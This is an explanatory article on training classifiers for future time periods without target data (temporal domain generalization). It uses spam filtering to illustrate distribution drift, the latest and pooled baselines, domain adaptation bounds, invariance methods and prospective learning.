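# Training classifiers for future data without any data from the future

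## A classifier whose training data end before it is used

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, usually by a rule learned from examples that people have labelled. Suppose a mail provider trains a spam filter on labelled mail from months 1 to T and starts using it at the beginning of month T+1. By then, spammers are using new scams and spellings, and the volume of spam has changed. The filter must classify the first message of the new month as soon as it arrives, so no mail from month T+1, labelled or unlabelled, is available for training. Researchers have tried to make up for the missing data by measuring how the mail changed from month to month up to T, extrapolating that change one month ahead, and fitting the filter to the forecast.

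The early papers on this problem use spam as an example. Lampert (2014), in *Predicting the Future Behavior of a Time-Varying Probability Distribution*, chooses it because nobody can halt the mail to collect a sample of the new kind and retrain. Kumagai and Iwata (2016), in *Learning Future Classifiers without Additional Data*, add the harsher case of antivirus software on a computer with no network connection. The computer can still catch a virus from a USB stick, but it never receives the vendor's updates to its classifier.

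### The problem in symbols

We divide time into equal periods. Each input $x$, such as the word counts of a message, has a label $y$, such as spam or legitimate. In period $t$, inputs and labels come from a joint distribution $P_t(x, y)$, which gives the probability of each combination of input and label. Drift is any change in this distribution from one period to another.

The source periods are the past ones, 1 to $T$. For each of them the provider holds a labelled set

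$$S_t = \{(x_{t,i},\, y_{t,i}) : 1 \le i \le n_t\}$$

of $n_t$ examples, drawn independently from $P_t$. The target period is the later one in which the classifier has to work, usually $T+1$, and it supplies nothing for training. The horizon is the distance from the last observed period to the target period: one step for $T+1$, three for $T+3$. Lampert's method reaches one step ahead. Kumagai and Iwata set out to find classifiers for $T+1$, $T+2$ and so on, and Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, drop the equal spacing as well and ask for a classifier at any future timestamp.

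The goal is a classifier $h$ with low expected error in the target period:

$$R_{T+1}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_{T+1}}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

Nobody can directly estimate $R_{T+1}$ before the target period begins. The usual check, counting errors on held-out labelled data, estimates the error under the old distributions. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured how much this error can differ from the error on later data. They trained image and text models on all data up to a cutoff date and tested each model on the periods before and after it. The kinds of model with the highest accuracy inside the training period lost accuracy fastest afterwards. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to those models' reliance on sharp, local features, which are often the ones that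 change most. So a provider who picks a filter by its score on held-out old mail may well pick one that loses accuracy quickly.

### Three kinds of drift

The joint distribution factors in two ways, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models of student learning, sorts drift by the factor that moves:

$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(y \mid x)\,P_t(x) = P_t(x \mid y)\,P_t(y)$$

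**The inputs change.** $P_t(x)$ changes while $P_t(y \mid x)$ stays the same, which most papers call covariate shift. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* gives examples from real mail of the early 2000s, including spellings such as "v.ia.g.ra", which spammers adopted once filters began to scan message bodies. A reader would have called such a message spam in any month, but the filter has no examples like it because none had appeared before. The review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) describes spam drift in a similar way, with people's idea of an unwanted message able to stay the same while the statistics of spam change.

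**The class proportions change.** In label shift, $P_t(y)$ changes while $P_t(x \mid y)$ stays the same. For example, spam looks the same as before but makes up a larger or smaller share of mail. In one month of mail logged by a single user, Fawcett found that the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. He also estimated that the weekly share in 2002 ranged from 67% to 99%, though he had to combine one person's spam with another's legitimate mail. These figures are too old to be a good guide to today's mail, but they show how widely the proportion can vary.

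**The rule linking input to label changes.** A change in $P_t(y \mid x)$ is called real drift, or concept drift in the narrow sense. For example, the words "nigeria" and "assistance" became strong signs of spam during a 2002 burst of "Nigerian money" scam messages, in which the sender asks for help in moving a fortune out of a Nigerian bank. The probable label of a message could therefore differ from what it was before the scam, even if its word counts were the same.

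In that last example, the rule changed only for a filter that works on word counts. A person who read the whole message would have called it spam in any year. The kind of drift therefore depends partly on the choice of $x$, and a richer input can turn a change in the rule into a change in the inputs alone.

Label shift is also less innocent than it looks. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) counts a change in class proportions as "virtual" drift, the sort that leaves the decision boundary valid. Where the classes overlap, that is too generous. Take a phrase that occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, and suppose that blocking a good message costs ten times as much as letting a bad one through. Blocking then pays only if the probability of spam exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. On a day when 32% of the mail is spam, Bayes' rule gives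 a message with the phrase a probability of

$$\frac{0.32 \times 0.20}{0.32 \times 0.20 + 0.68 \times 0.02} \approx 0.82$$

and the filter should deliver it. On a day when 90% is spam the same sum gives 0.99, and the filter should block it. Neither kind of mail has changed at all.

The same paper does usefully point out that accuracy depends on the class proportions even when the classifier doesn't change. A filter that catches 95% of spam and passes 99% of good mail has an accuracy of 97.7% on the first of those days and 95.4% on the second. Anyone tracking only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the filter had got worse.

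Holzinger and Colletti note that the three kinds tend to occur together in real data. Papers also define "concept drift" differently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses it for any change in the joint distribution, while Holzinger and Colletti use it only for changes in $P_t(y \mid x)$. Below, "drift" on its own has the broader meaning.

### Two classifiers that need no forecast

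The provider can always do without a forecast, and there are two obvious ways to do so.

The latest classifier is trained only on $S_T$, the data from the last observed period, and is used unchanged from then on. The term also covers a classifier that the provider updates month by month, ending with $S_T$. Anyone who uses it assumes that the next period will resemble the last one, or at least that the best rule for $P_T$ will still be a good rule for $P_{T+1}$.

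The pooled classifier comes from all the source periods together, with the dates thrown away. With $N = n_1 + \dots + n_T$ examples in all, training minimises the average loss over the mixture

$$\bar{P} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{n_t}{N}\, P_t$$

and the bet is that the next period will look like the average of the past, or that one rule serves every period well enough. The attraction is the amount of data. With twelve months of equal size, the latest classifier makes do with a twelfth of the labels.

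Both bets go wrong on a synthetic data set of Kumagai and Iwata's. Two classes of points sit on opposite sides of a circle, and both move round it by 9 degrees per period. The classifiers are trained on periods 1 to 10 and tested on periods 11 to 20. The score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pooled classifier scored 0.512. Its boundary fits the average position of the training periods, about 50 degrees round the circle, and the test periods lie between 50 and 130 degrees further on, so it ranks the classes correctly in the first half of the test and backwards in the second. The latest classifier starts only 9 degrees behind and scored 0.930. Most of its loss probably comes near the end, when the classes have moved a quarter turn from where it was trained.

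Kumagai and Iwata then sped the movement up to 90 degrees per period. The latest classifier fell to 0.459, which the geometry again explains. Of the ten test periods, two have the classes where period 10 had them, three have them swapped, and five have them at right angles, where the old boundary is no better than chance, so the expected average is 0.45. The pooled classifier scored 0.400. The better of their forecast classifiers, which they built by extrapolating from the source periods, scored 1.000 on the same data and 0.967 on the slow version. The movement in both versions is perfectly regular, which makes them about as easy to forecast as data can be.

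On natural data the pooled classifier often beats the latest one. In the same paper it did so on records of electricity demand (0.915 against 0.898) and on a small set of chess games (0.850 against 0.834). Bai, Ling and Zhao (2022), in *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks*, report a similar split between artificial and natural data. The latest classifier had a lower error rate on their two artificial data sets, whose inputs they rotate a little more in each period. These were a pair of interleaved crescents (14.9% against 22.4%) and handwritten digits (17.2% against 18.6%). The pooled classifier had a lower error rate on all three natural classification sets, including electricity demand (23.0% against 25.8%) and the popularity of online news (33.8% against 36.0%). On the news data it beat every other method in the comparison, including the forecasts. Bai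 and colleagues attribute this result to weak drift.

Even when the drift is a rotation, the latest classifier can do worse than the pooled one. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) also reports tests on rotated digits, and with the smaller of its two image models the latest classifier had an error rate of 45.9%, against 20.0% for the pooled one. This is probably because each period had only 200 images, which gave the latest classifier very little to learn from, and because the twenty periods made one full turn of the circle. The last test periods therefore came back close to the angle at which the training data had started, which favours the pooled classifier. Which baseline is stronger depends on the speed and shape of the drift and the amount of data per period, so a provider who wants to know has to train both.

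### What to forecast, and what to call it

A forecast can take three forms. The provider can estimate the distribution $P_{T+1}$ and train a classifier from that estimate. It can generate artificial training samples that imitate the mail of month T+1. Or it can directly extrapolate the classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its decision boundary, from their values in earlier periods.

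Lampert (2014) forecasts the distribution of future data. He called using such a forecast to train a classifier "predictive domain adaptation", and wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet studied how to extrapolate a time-varying distribution from sets of samples. Ordinary domain adaptation also fits a classifier to a target distribution, but typically needs at least unlabelled examples from it. Kumagai and Iwata (2016) introduced "future classifiers" and distinguished their work from Lampert's because they predict the decision boundary rather than the distribution. Won, Jansen and Carbonell (2018), in *Temporal Transfer Learning for Drift Adaptation*, called their version "drift projection" and remarked that prediction had received much less attention than detecting drift and adapting to it.

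The current name, temporal domain generalization, comes from a different line of research. Domain generalization trains a model on several source distributions so that it will work on an unseen one, and it usually treats the sources as an unordered collection, such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. The temporal version orders the sources by time and tries to learn from the order. Bai and colleagues define it with labelled data from $T$ time points and a test on an unseen later one. They also assume that the distribution changes "by following some patterns"; extrapolation requires some assumption of this kind.

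These names overlap. Bai and colleagues classify Kumagai and Iwata's work as continuous domain adaptation, although the 2016 future classifiers need no data from the target period and so fit the definition of temporal domain generalization. Other researchers use the term "evolving domains", as in *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (2025). Kumagai and Iwata also have another paper with a similar title, *Learning Latest Classifiers without Additional Labeled Data*. There, "latest" describes a classifier updated with new unlabelled data, which is nearly the opposite of the baseline described above.

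Below, "temporal domain generalization" means the whole problem, whatever the object of the forecast, and "predictive domain adaptation" means Lampert's approach through the distribution. The baselines go by different names in nearly every paper:

| Term | Kumagai and Iwata | Bai and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | time unit | domain | domain |
| Latest classifier, trained on the last period only | Present | LastDomain | LastDomain |
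| Latest classifier, updated period by period | Online | IncFinetune | IncFT |
| Pooled classifier | Batch | Offline | ERM |

ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for choosing the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training data.

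## Why domain adaptation needs unlabelled data from the new period

Most domain adaptation methods don't need target labels, but they do need target inputs, which for the mail provider are messages from the new month that nobody has marked yet. The usual name for this setting, unsupervised domain adaptation, doesn't make this requirement obvious. *Recent Advances in Transfer Learning for Cross-Dataset Visual Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines the setting as the case where target labels are missing but target inputs are plentiful.

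### Reweighting the old mail

Importance weighting keeps the old labelled messages and counts some of them more heavily than others. If only the inputs have changed, so that $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in both periods, the target error of a classifier $h$ equals a weighted average over the source distribution:

$$R_{\text{tgt}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{src}}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(x)}{p_{\text{src}}(x)}$$

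If a kind of message is three times as common in the new month as in the old mail, each labelled example of it counts three times. The labels all come from old mail, but calculating $w$ also requires an estimate of its numerator, which describes the new mail.

In *Learning Latest Classifiers without Additional Labeled Data* (2017), Kumagai and Iwata do this with a method called unconstrained least-squares importance fitting. They model the weight as a sum of bell-shaped bumps, $\hat w(x) = \sum_m \alpha_m \psi_m(x)$, and choose the heights $\alpha$ that minimise

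$$\alpha^\top H \alpha - 2\,\alpha^\top g + \rho\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2$$

The matrix $H$ contains averages over the old inputs, the vector $g$ contains the average of each bump over the new inputs, and $\rho$ keeps the heights small. The bumps are also centred on new inputs. Without new mail, we can't compute $g$ or choose where to centre the bumps.

An example with one number per message makes the gap plain. Let $x$ be the length of a message on a standardised scale, and suppose that in the last observed month it follows $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Next month the mean moves by one unit, but the provider doesn't know which way, so the future is either $N(1,1)$ or $N(-1,1)$. Dividing the densities gives the correct weights for each case:

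$$\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{\,x - 1/2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{e^{-(x+1)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{-x - 1/2}$$

A message with $x = 2$ should have a weight of about 4.5 if mail is getting longer and 0.08 if it is getting shorter. The old sample is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to choose between the two sets of weights, however large it is.

A wrong guess can be expensive. Say that unusually short and unusually long messages, those with $|x| > 1$, are spam in every month, and that the filter can use only one cut-off. On the old mail, "block if $x > 1$" and "block if $x < -1$" each miss one kind of spam, and each has an error of 15.9%. If the mean moves to 1, blocking the long messages has an error of 2.3% and blocking the short ones has an error of 50%. If it moves to −1, the two figures swap. (A filter with two cut-offs would be right every month and wouldn't need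 weights at all. Weighting matters most when the classifier is too simple for the true rule.)

Data from earlier months would help. If the mean was −2 two months ago and −1 last month, $N(1,1)$ looks more likely. But a provider who reasons this way is forecasting rather than doing domain adaptation.

Even the right weights can only reuse what the old mail contains. When the mean moves by $\mu$, the mean squared weight is $e^{\mu^2}$, and a common rule of thumb is to divide the number of old messages by that figure to get the equivalent number of new ones. By this rule, 1,000 old messages are equivalent to about 370 new ones when the mean moves by 1, and it takes about 8,000 old messages to match a single new one when the mean moves by 3.

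### Proportions, features and guessed labels

If only the class proportions have changed, the provider needs a single number, the new share of spam $\pi$, and can get it from unlabelled mail. Take the earlier filter, which catches 95% of spam and wrongly blocks 1% of good mail. The share of all mail that it blocks is

$$q = 0.95\,\pi + 0.01\,(1 - \pi)$$

so $\pi = (q - 0.01)/0.94$. If the filter blocks 85.6% of the new mail, spam makes up 90% of it. The target inputs come in as the count $q$, and without them the provider would have to supply a forecast of $\pi$.

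Feature alignment is the main approach for neural networks. The early layers of a network turn each input into a list of numbers, its features, and alignment trains those layers until old and new inputs have the same distribution of features. The classifier on top learns from the old inputs, which have labels, in the hope that it will also work on the new ones. In the adversarial version, a second network learns to tell old features from new ones, while the feature layers learn to produce features it can't tell apart. Other versions reduce a distance between the two sets of features. All of these versions need new inputs throughout training.

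Alignment can fail even when new mail is plentiful. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both months, any classifier that uses them blocks the same share of mail in both. So if the true share of spam rises from 32% to 90%, the classifier's error rates in the two months must add up to at least 58%. *On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2019) addresses this kind of change in proportions within the adversarial approach.

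Self-training, which Zhang and colleagues list as "self labelling", turns the target inputs into training examples. The provider trains a classifier on old mail, uses it to label the new mail, adds those messages to the training set with their guessed labels (pseudo-labels), and repeats the cycle until it converges. The method needs new mail because those are the messages it labels.

### The error bound, and the part nobody can check

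Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what has to be true for a classifier trained on one distribution to do well on another. They consider two classes and a fixed family $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, such as all linear ones. For every $h$ in the family,

$$R_{\text{tgt}}(h) \;\le\; R_{\text{src}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P_{\text{src}}, P_{\text{tgt}}) + \lambda$$

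The first term on the right is the ordinary source error. The divergence $d$ measures how differently two classifiers from the family can behave on old and new inputs:

$$d = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \Big| \Pr_{\text{src}}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{\text{tgt}}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \Big|$$

And $\lambda$ is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the family achieves:

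$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big[ R_{\text{src}}(h') + R_{\text{tgt}}(h') \big]$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on target inputs. By the definition of $d$, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most $d/2$. Their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the result.

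The divergence involves no labels, so unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it. The provider marks every old message 0 and every new message 1, and trains a classifier to separate them. If its error rates on the two sets are $e_0$ and $e_1$, the estimate is $2(1 - e_0 - e_1)$, which is 0 when the months are indistinguishable and 2 when the classifier separates them perfectly. (Strictly, this classifier has to come from the family of rules that mark where two members of $\mathcal{H}$ disagree.) The estimate requires samples from both months, and they must be large for the guarantee to be informative. For a family of complexity (VC dimension) 10, with 10,000 messages from each month and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is about 0.57. That already exceeds the 0.5 error rate of random guessing, before the other terms are added. Reducing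 the allowance to 0.1 takes roughly 450,000 messages from each month. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities must be small than for computing an error rate.

The last term, $\lambda$, contains the target error, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating it usually requires at least some labelled target data. A large $\lambda$ can't be detected from unlabelled mail. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution in both months but every label has flipped. The divergence is 0, but a classifier with error $e$ in the old month has error $1 - e$ in the new one. The two errors always add up to 1, so $\lambda = 1$. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) concludes more generally that if the joint error is too large, a classifier trained on the source can never be approximately correct on the target.

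This also limits what alignment can guarantee, because training features to shrink $d$ may increase $\lambda$. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an observation that the best joint error, $\lambda$, was much higher with features from DANN, a standard adversarial method, than with features from an ordinary pre-trained image network without alignment.

The bound also doesn't account for the direction of drift. For the message lengths above and the rule "block if $x > 1$", the source error is 0.159, half the divergence is 0.383 and $\lambda$ is 0.181, whichever way the mean moves. The bound is therefore 72% in both cases, but the actual error is 2.3% in one and 50% in the other. Even a provider who knew the exact size of the coming drift, but not its direction, would not know which filter to use.

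### When each prediction is due at once

A provider can use any of these methods if it can wait a day to collect a batch of new mail. They don't work for a filter that has to classify each message on arrival, so some researchers have tried adapting the filter with whatever messages have arrived so far.

In *Burn After Reading*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2021) want to protect privacy by deleting users' data straight after use, so their system adapts to each small batch of target inputs, classifies it and erases it. They explain that standard methods work poorly under this constraint. Adversarial alignment relies on comparing many pairings of source and target batches. With 1,000 batches of each, an offline method can draw on up to a million pairings, while by their count an online one has seen at most 1,500 when it reaches its 500th batch. Clustering methods need the whole target set. Yang,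 Gao and colleagues instead pair each target batch with several random source batches and train a separate classifier on each pairing. The classifiers then exchange pseudo-labels, keeping only those with a predicted probability of at least 0.95. This makes better use of a small batch, but the system still needs that batch of target inputs before it can adapt and classify them.

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model during use, without access to the source data. One well-known method, TENT, adjusts the model to make its predictions on a batch more confident. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to Adapt to Online Streams with Distribution Shifts* that many such methods need a large batch from a single distribution, and that in a real stream nobody knows how long a distribution will last. Their example is a car camera at night, when darkness lasts for hours and a flash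 of lightning for seconds.

Wu and colleagues' method works on one input at a time. At step $t$ the model receives an image $x_t$, rotates it, and takes a training step on recognising the rotation, which is known without a human label. Then it classifies $x_t$ with the updated parameters. During the original training, they simulate this process on artificial streams so that the starting parameters adapt well to such updates. On standard image sets with added noise, blur and weather effects, they report accuracy more than 3% above competing methods when each distribution lasts only a short time.

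Of the methods here, test-time training comes closest to what the spam filter needs, because it doesn't have to wait for a batch of messages. But it must run a training step before every answer, and it needs a self-supervised task that helps with the real one. Predicting rotation works for photographs, but there is no obvious equivalent for word counts. For the first message of the month, the model can adapt using only that message, although the drift since the last labelled mail may be large.

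*Progressive Conservative Adaptation for Evolving Target Domains* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) needs inputs from the new period, although adapting to "evolving" targets sounds even closer to forecasting. The method trains on a labelled source and a sequence of unlabelled target sets whose distribution gradually moves. It represents each class by a prototype, the average of its members' features. When new inputs arrive, it gives each one the label of the nearest prototype, provided the second-nearest is clearly further away, and then moves the nearest prototype towards that input. The prototypes therefore move only after the data has drifted.

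Zhao and colleagues also assume a maximum rate of change, $d(P_s, P_t) \le \alpha\,|s - t|$. A provider that assumes such a rate could bound the divergence between months $T$ and $T+1$ without any new mail. But $N(1,1)$ and $N(-1,1)$ are equally far from $N(0,1)$, so the assumption gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

### Fresh mail without fresh labels

Kumagai and Iwata (2017) measured how much new inputs help when they are available. Their spam data are 11,905 messages that one person received between February 2003 and January 2004. They took labels from month $n$, unlabelled mail from month $n+1$ and test mail from month $n+2$, and repeated this for ten values of $n$.

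New mail contains new words as well as changed frequencies of old ones. With equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled messages, the labelled mail had about 14,900 distinct features on average, and the unlabelled mail added about 11,000 not found in the labelled mail. Importance weighting can't help with a word that occurs in none of the old messages. Kumagai and Iwata therefore use the new mail to learn which new words go with which old ones. If a new product name often appears with "free" and "order", the model fills in an expected count for that name in old messages containing those words. Many of these messages are labelled spam, so the classifier learns to treat the new name as a sign of spam. The method averages over the uncertainty in the filled-in counts and weights each old message by an importance ratio based only on the old words.

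| Method | Spam (AUC) | Malicious web addresses (AUC) | Malware traffic logs (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 0.8376 | 0.9838 | 0.6399 |
| Importance weights only | 0.8393 | 0.9839 | 0.6403 |
| New features only | 0.8371 | 0.9839 | 0.6482 |
| Both | 0.8691 | 0.9845 | 0.6489 |

On spam, neither half of the method helped by itself, but the two together gained about three points. On the traffic logs, nearly all of the gain came from the new features, and on web addresses there was hardly any gain. The method also makes two strong assumptions, that $P(y \mid x)$ does not change and that the new words related to the old ones in past mail as they do now. The second is odd because nobody was using the new words then.

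The unlabelled mail came from month $n+1$ and the test mail from month $n+2$, so the classifier still trained on nothing from the target period. The unlabelled mail covered part of the gap between the labelled mail and the test mail. For the rest, the classifier relied on month $n+2$ being like month $n+1$. A provider whose labels lag behind its mail can use its recent unlabelled mail in the same way.

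### Rules that hold in every period

If inputs from the target period are unavailable, one alternative is to look for a rule that has held in every past period and hope that it continues to hold. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows, most of them on green pasture. A classifier may learn to recognise the grass and then fail on a cow on a beach. If the share of cows on grass differs between two collections of photographs, a training method can detect that the link between cow and grass is unstable.

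Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features $\Phi$ such that one classifier $w$ on top of them is the best possible in every training environment $e$ at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e$$

"Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM) gives a small example in which $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The best prediction of $Y$ from both gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. That weight is 0.91 in an environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 0.95 in one with $\sigma^2 = 20$, so a model fitted to pooled data from both relies heavily on $X_2$. In a later environment with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the right weight would be 0.09. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in every environment, and IRM is meant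 to find this rule.

A related approach, now usually called GroupDRO, trains the classifier to minimise its error in its worst period. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, the resulting classifier is a stationary point of some weighted average of the per-period errors. It is therefore similar to the pooled classifier, but with more weight on the difficult periods.

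Neither IRM nor GroupDRO uses the order of the periods. If the mean message length over three months was −2, then −1, then 0, the obvious next value is 1, but if the months were in reverse order it would be −3. Both methods have the same objective in either case, so they return the same classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues object to shuffling examples from different sources together because it destroys information about how the distribution changes. Treating months as an unordered set also loses some of that information, including the direction of the drift.

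IRM has problems even when order doesn't matter. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, in a linear setting, IRM finds the right features once the environments outnumber the dimensions of the unstable features. With fewer environments, a classifier that uses only unstable features can have a lower training error than the correct one. Twelve months of mail would provide only twelve environments, far too few if hundreds of words have shifting associations. In the non-linear case, IRM fails unless the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, and a future month may well fall outside the range of past months. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that there may be several invariant rules, and that the one that performs best on past environments can perform poorly on others.

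One advantage invariance still has over forecasting is that the drift needn't follow a pattern. If some feature of a scam stays the same while everything around it changes erratically, a method that finds that feature will do well, even though there is no trend to extrapolate.

### Knowing only the date

Even without data from the target period, the provider always knows when it is. *AdaGraph* (Mancini, Rota Bulò and colleagues, 2019) uses metadata of this kind in place of target data. It trains on one labelled set of images and several unlabelled ones, each with metadata such as a year or a camera position. It too calls its task predictive domain adaptation, but its target can be any unseen combination of metadata, not only a later time.

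Most of the network is common to all the sets. Each set $v$ has its own parameters $\theta_v$ only in the normalisation layers, which rescale the features. For a target with metadata but no images, AdaGraph takes a weighted average of the known parameters:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{tgt}} = \frac{\sum_v \omega_v\,\theta_v}{\sum_v \omega_v}, \qquad \omega_v = e^{-\text{distance}(\text{tgt},\,v)}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one after the division, so the result always stays within the range of the known values. That works well for a missing year between two observed ones, but for a future year it only averages past values. Suppose that a parameter was 1, 2 and 3 in 2001, 2002 and 2003, and that distance is the number of years. The trend points to 4 in 2004, but the formula gives 2.58, which is worse than keeping the value from 2003. It also gives 2.58 for every later year, because moving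 the target further away shrinks all the weights by the same factor. To forecast, the method needs a way to continue a trend past its last point, as well as a date as an input.

### Choosing by what data arrive, and when

Even a few target labels are valuable, because they are the only direct evidence on $\lambda$. Ben-David and colleagues consider a new user who has marked a handful of messages as spam, and train on a weighted sum of the errors, with weight $\alpha$ on the target error and $1 - \alpha$ on the source error. This weighted error differs from the true target error by at most $(1-\alpha)(d/2 + \lambda)$. A large $\alpha$ reduces this bound but relies heavily on very few examples. In their tests on product reviews, intermediate values did better than using either set alone or weighting all examples equally.

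For everyone else, the choice depends on what is in hand when the prediction is due:

| Available at that moment | Reasonable choice | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| A few target labels | Train on old and new together, with extra weight on the new | The old data are still informative |
| A batch of target inputs | Importance weighting | $P(y \mid x)$ is unchanged and the old inputs cover the new ones |
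| A batch of target inputs | Re-estimate the class proportions | $P(x \mid y)$ is unchanged |
| A batch of target inputs | Alignment or self-training | One classifier can do well in both periods |
| Inputs newer than the last labels but older than the target | The same methods, aimed at the newest inputs | Little drift in the remaining gap |
| Only the input to be classified | Test-time adaptation | A helpful self-supervised task, and time for an update |
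| Only a date, between observed periods | Interpolate by date | Gradual change |
| Only a date, after all observed periods | Forecast classifier | Past changes form a pattern that continues |
| Only a date, and no usable pattern | Invariance method, pooled classifier or latest classifier | Some rule carries over from the past |

The provider from the opening example is in one of the last two rows, and has only the source periods to judge which.

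## How to tell whether a shift can be predicted

Data from past periods don't by themselves limit what the next period can be like. Suppose there are two possible versions of next month's mail, identical except that every label is swapped. As with the flipped labels above, a filter's error rates on the two add up to 1. Months 1 to $T$ could have come before either version, so every filter's average error across the two is 50%, however the provider trained it. By this no-free-lunch argument, a filter that beats chance in some futures does worse than chance in others. Ruling out the swapped version, absurd as it is for real mail, requires an assumption about how mail changes.

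Every forecast needs such an assumption, and a general belief in regularity isn't enough. A sequence is stationary and ergodic if its statistics stay the same over time and its long-run averages settle down. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) cites results from the 1970s and 1980s showing that, even with this much regularity, no method can learn from a finite past to make the best possible predictions for every such sequence.

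### Regular flips and random flips

Suppose the labelling rule reverses every month. Messages with $x > 0$ are spam in odd months, and messages with $x < 0$ are spam in even months. The latest classifier applies the current month's rule, so it is always wrong about the next month and always right about the month after that. The pooled classifier is trained on about as much mail under one rule as under the other, and whichever rule it learns will be right in half of all later months. A classifier that takes the month as an input can switch rules and never make a mistake.

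Now suppose that a fair coin decides the rule each month. Nothing the provider knows at the end of month $T$ helps to predict the next toss, so every classifier has an expected error of 50%. Past data can help to distinguish this case from regular alternation. A coin produces twelve months of strict alternation with a probability of only 1 in 2,048, so a provider who saw them would have good reason to prefer the regular pattern. But a rule that alternates for twelve months and then stops would fit the same data equally well.

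De Silva and colleagues also analyse a case in between, where the rule switches with probability 0.9 at each step and stays the same with probability 0.1. If the provider knows the current rule, the lowest possible error at horizon $k$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.8^k\right)$$

This is 10% for the next month, 34% five months ahead and 45% ten months ahead. The same drift goes from easy to predict to nearly impossible as the horizon lengthens.

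Some predictable changes do little harm to a fixed classifier. In an earlier paper also called *Prospective Learning*, The Future Learning Collective (2022) ran two tests in which the task changed every 500 examples. In one test, two clouds of points centred at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ swapped labels at each change. The error of a classifier that kept updating on new examples peaked at every swap, and a pooled classifier learned one task and failed on the other. In the other test, the centres alternated between that pair and $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so one class was always on the right. There the pooled classifier steadily improved, because the rule "right or left of zero" has an error of 15.9% in both tasks. The best rule for each task has an error of 7.9%, so a perfect forecast would reduce the error by only eight percentage points. When the labels swap, a fixed classifier averages 50% error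 and the best rule for each task again has 7.9%, so a perfect forecast would reduce the error by about 42 points.

### A classifier that takes the time as an input

Prospective learning is De Silva and colleagues' framework for problems in which the best classifier changes over time. The learner doesn't choose one classifier. It chooses a sequence $h = (h_1, h_2, \dots)$ with one classifier for every time step, past and future. This is the same as choosing a single classifier $h(s, x)$ that takes the time $s$ as an input along with the message $x$. After seeing data up to time $t$, the learner wants a low average loss over the whole future:

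$$\bar\ell_t(h) = \limsup_{\tau \to \infty} \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{s=t+1}^{t+\tau} \ell\big(h_s(x_s),\, y_s\big)$$

The "limsup" equals the ordinary long-run average when that average converges. The prospective risk $R_t(h)$ is the expected value of this loss given the data so far. The prospective Bayes risk $R_t^*$ is the lowest prospective risk that any learner could achieve with those data. This Bayes risk is 0 for the regular flips and 50% for the coin.

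The prospective Bayes risk is also 50% for the rule that switches with probability 0.9, because the few steps that a learner can predict are a negligible share of an endless future. De Silva and colleagues therefore consider a version that gives each later step 10% less weight than the one before, which lowers the Bayes risk to 35.7%. Next month can still be predictable when the prospective Bayes risk is at chance level. The one-step risk for this rule is 10%, and that figure matters most to a provider who retrains every month.

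Ordinary training minimises the average loss on past data, and time-aware training does the same with the time as an extra input:

$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_t} \frac{1}{t} \sum_{s=1}^{t} \ell\big(h_s(x_s),\, y_s\big)$$

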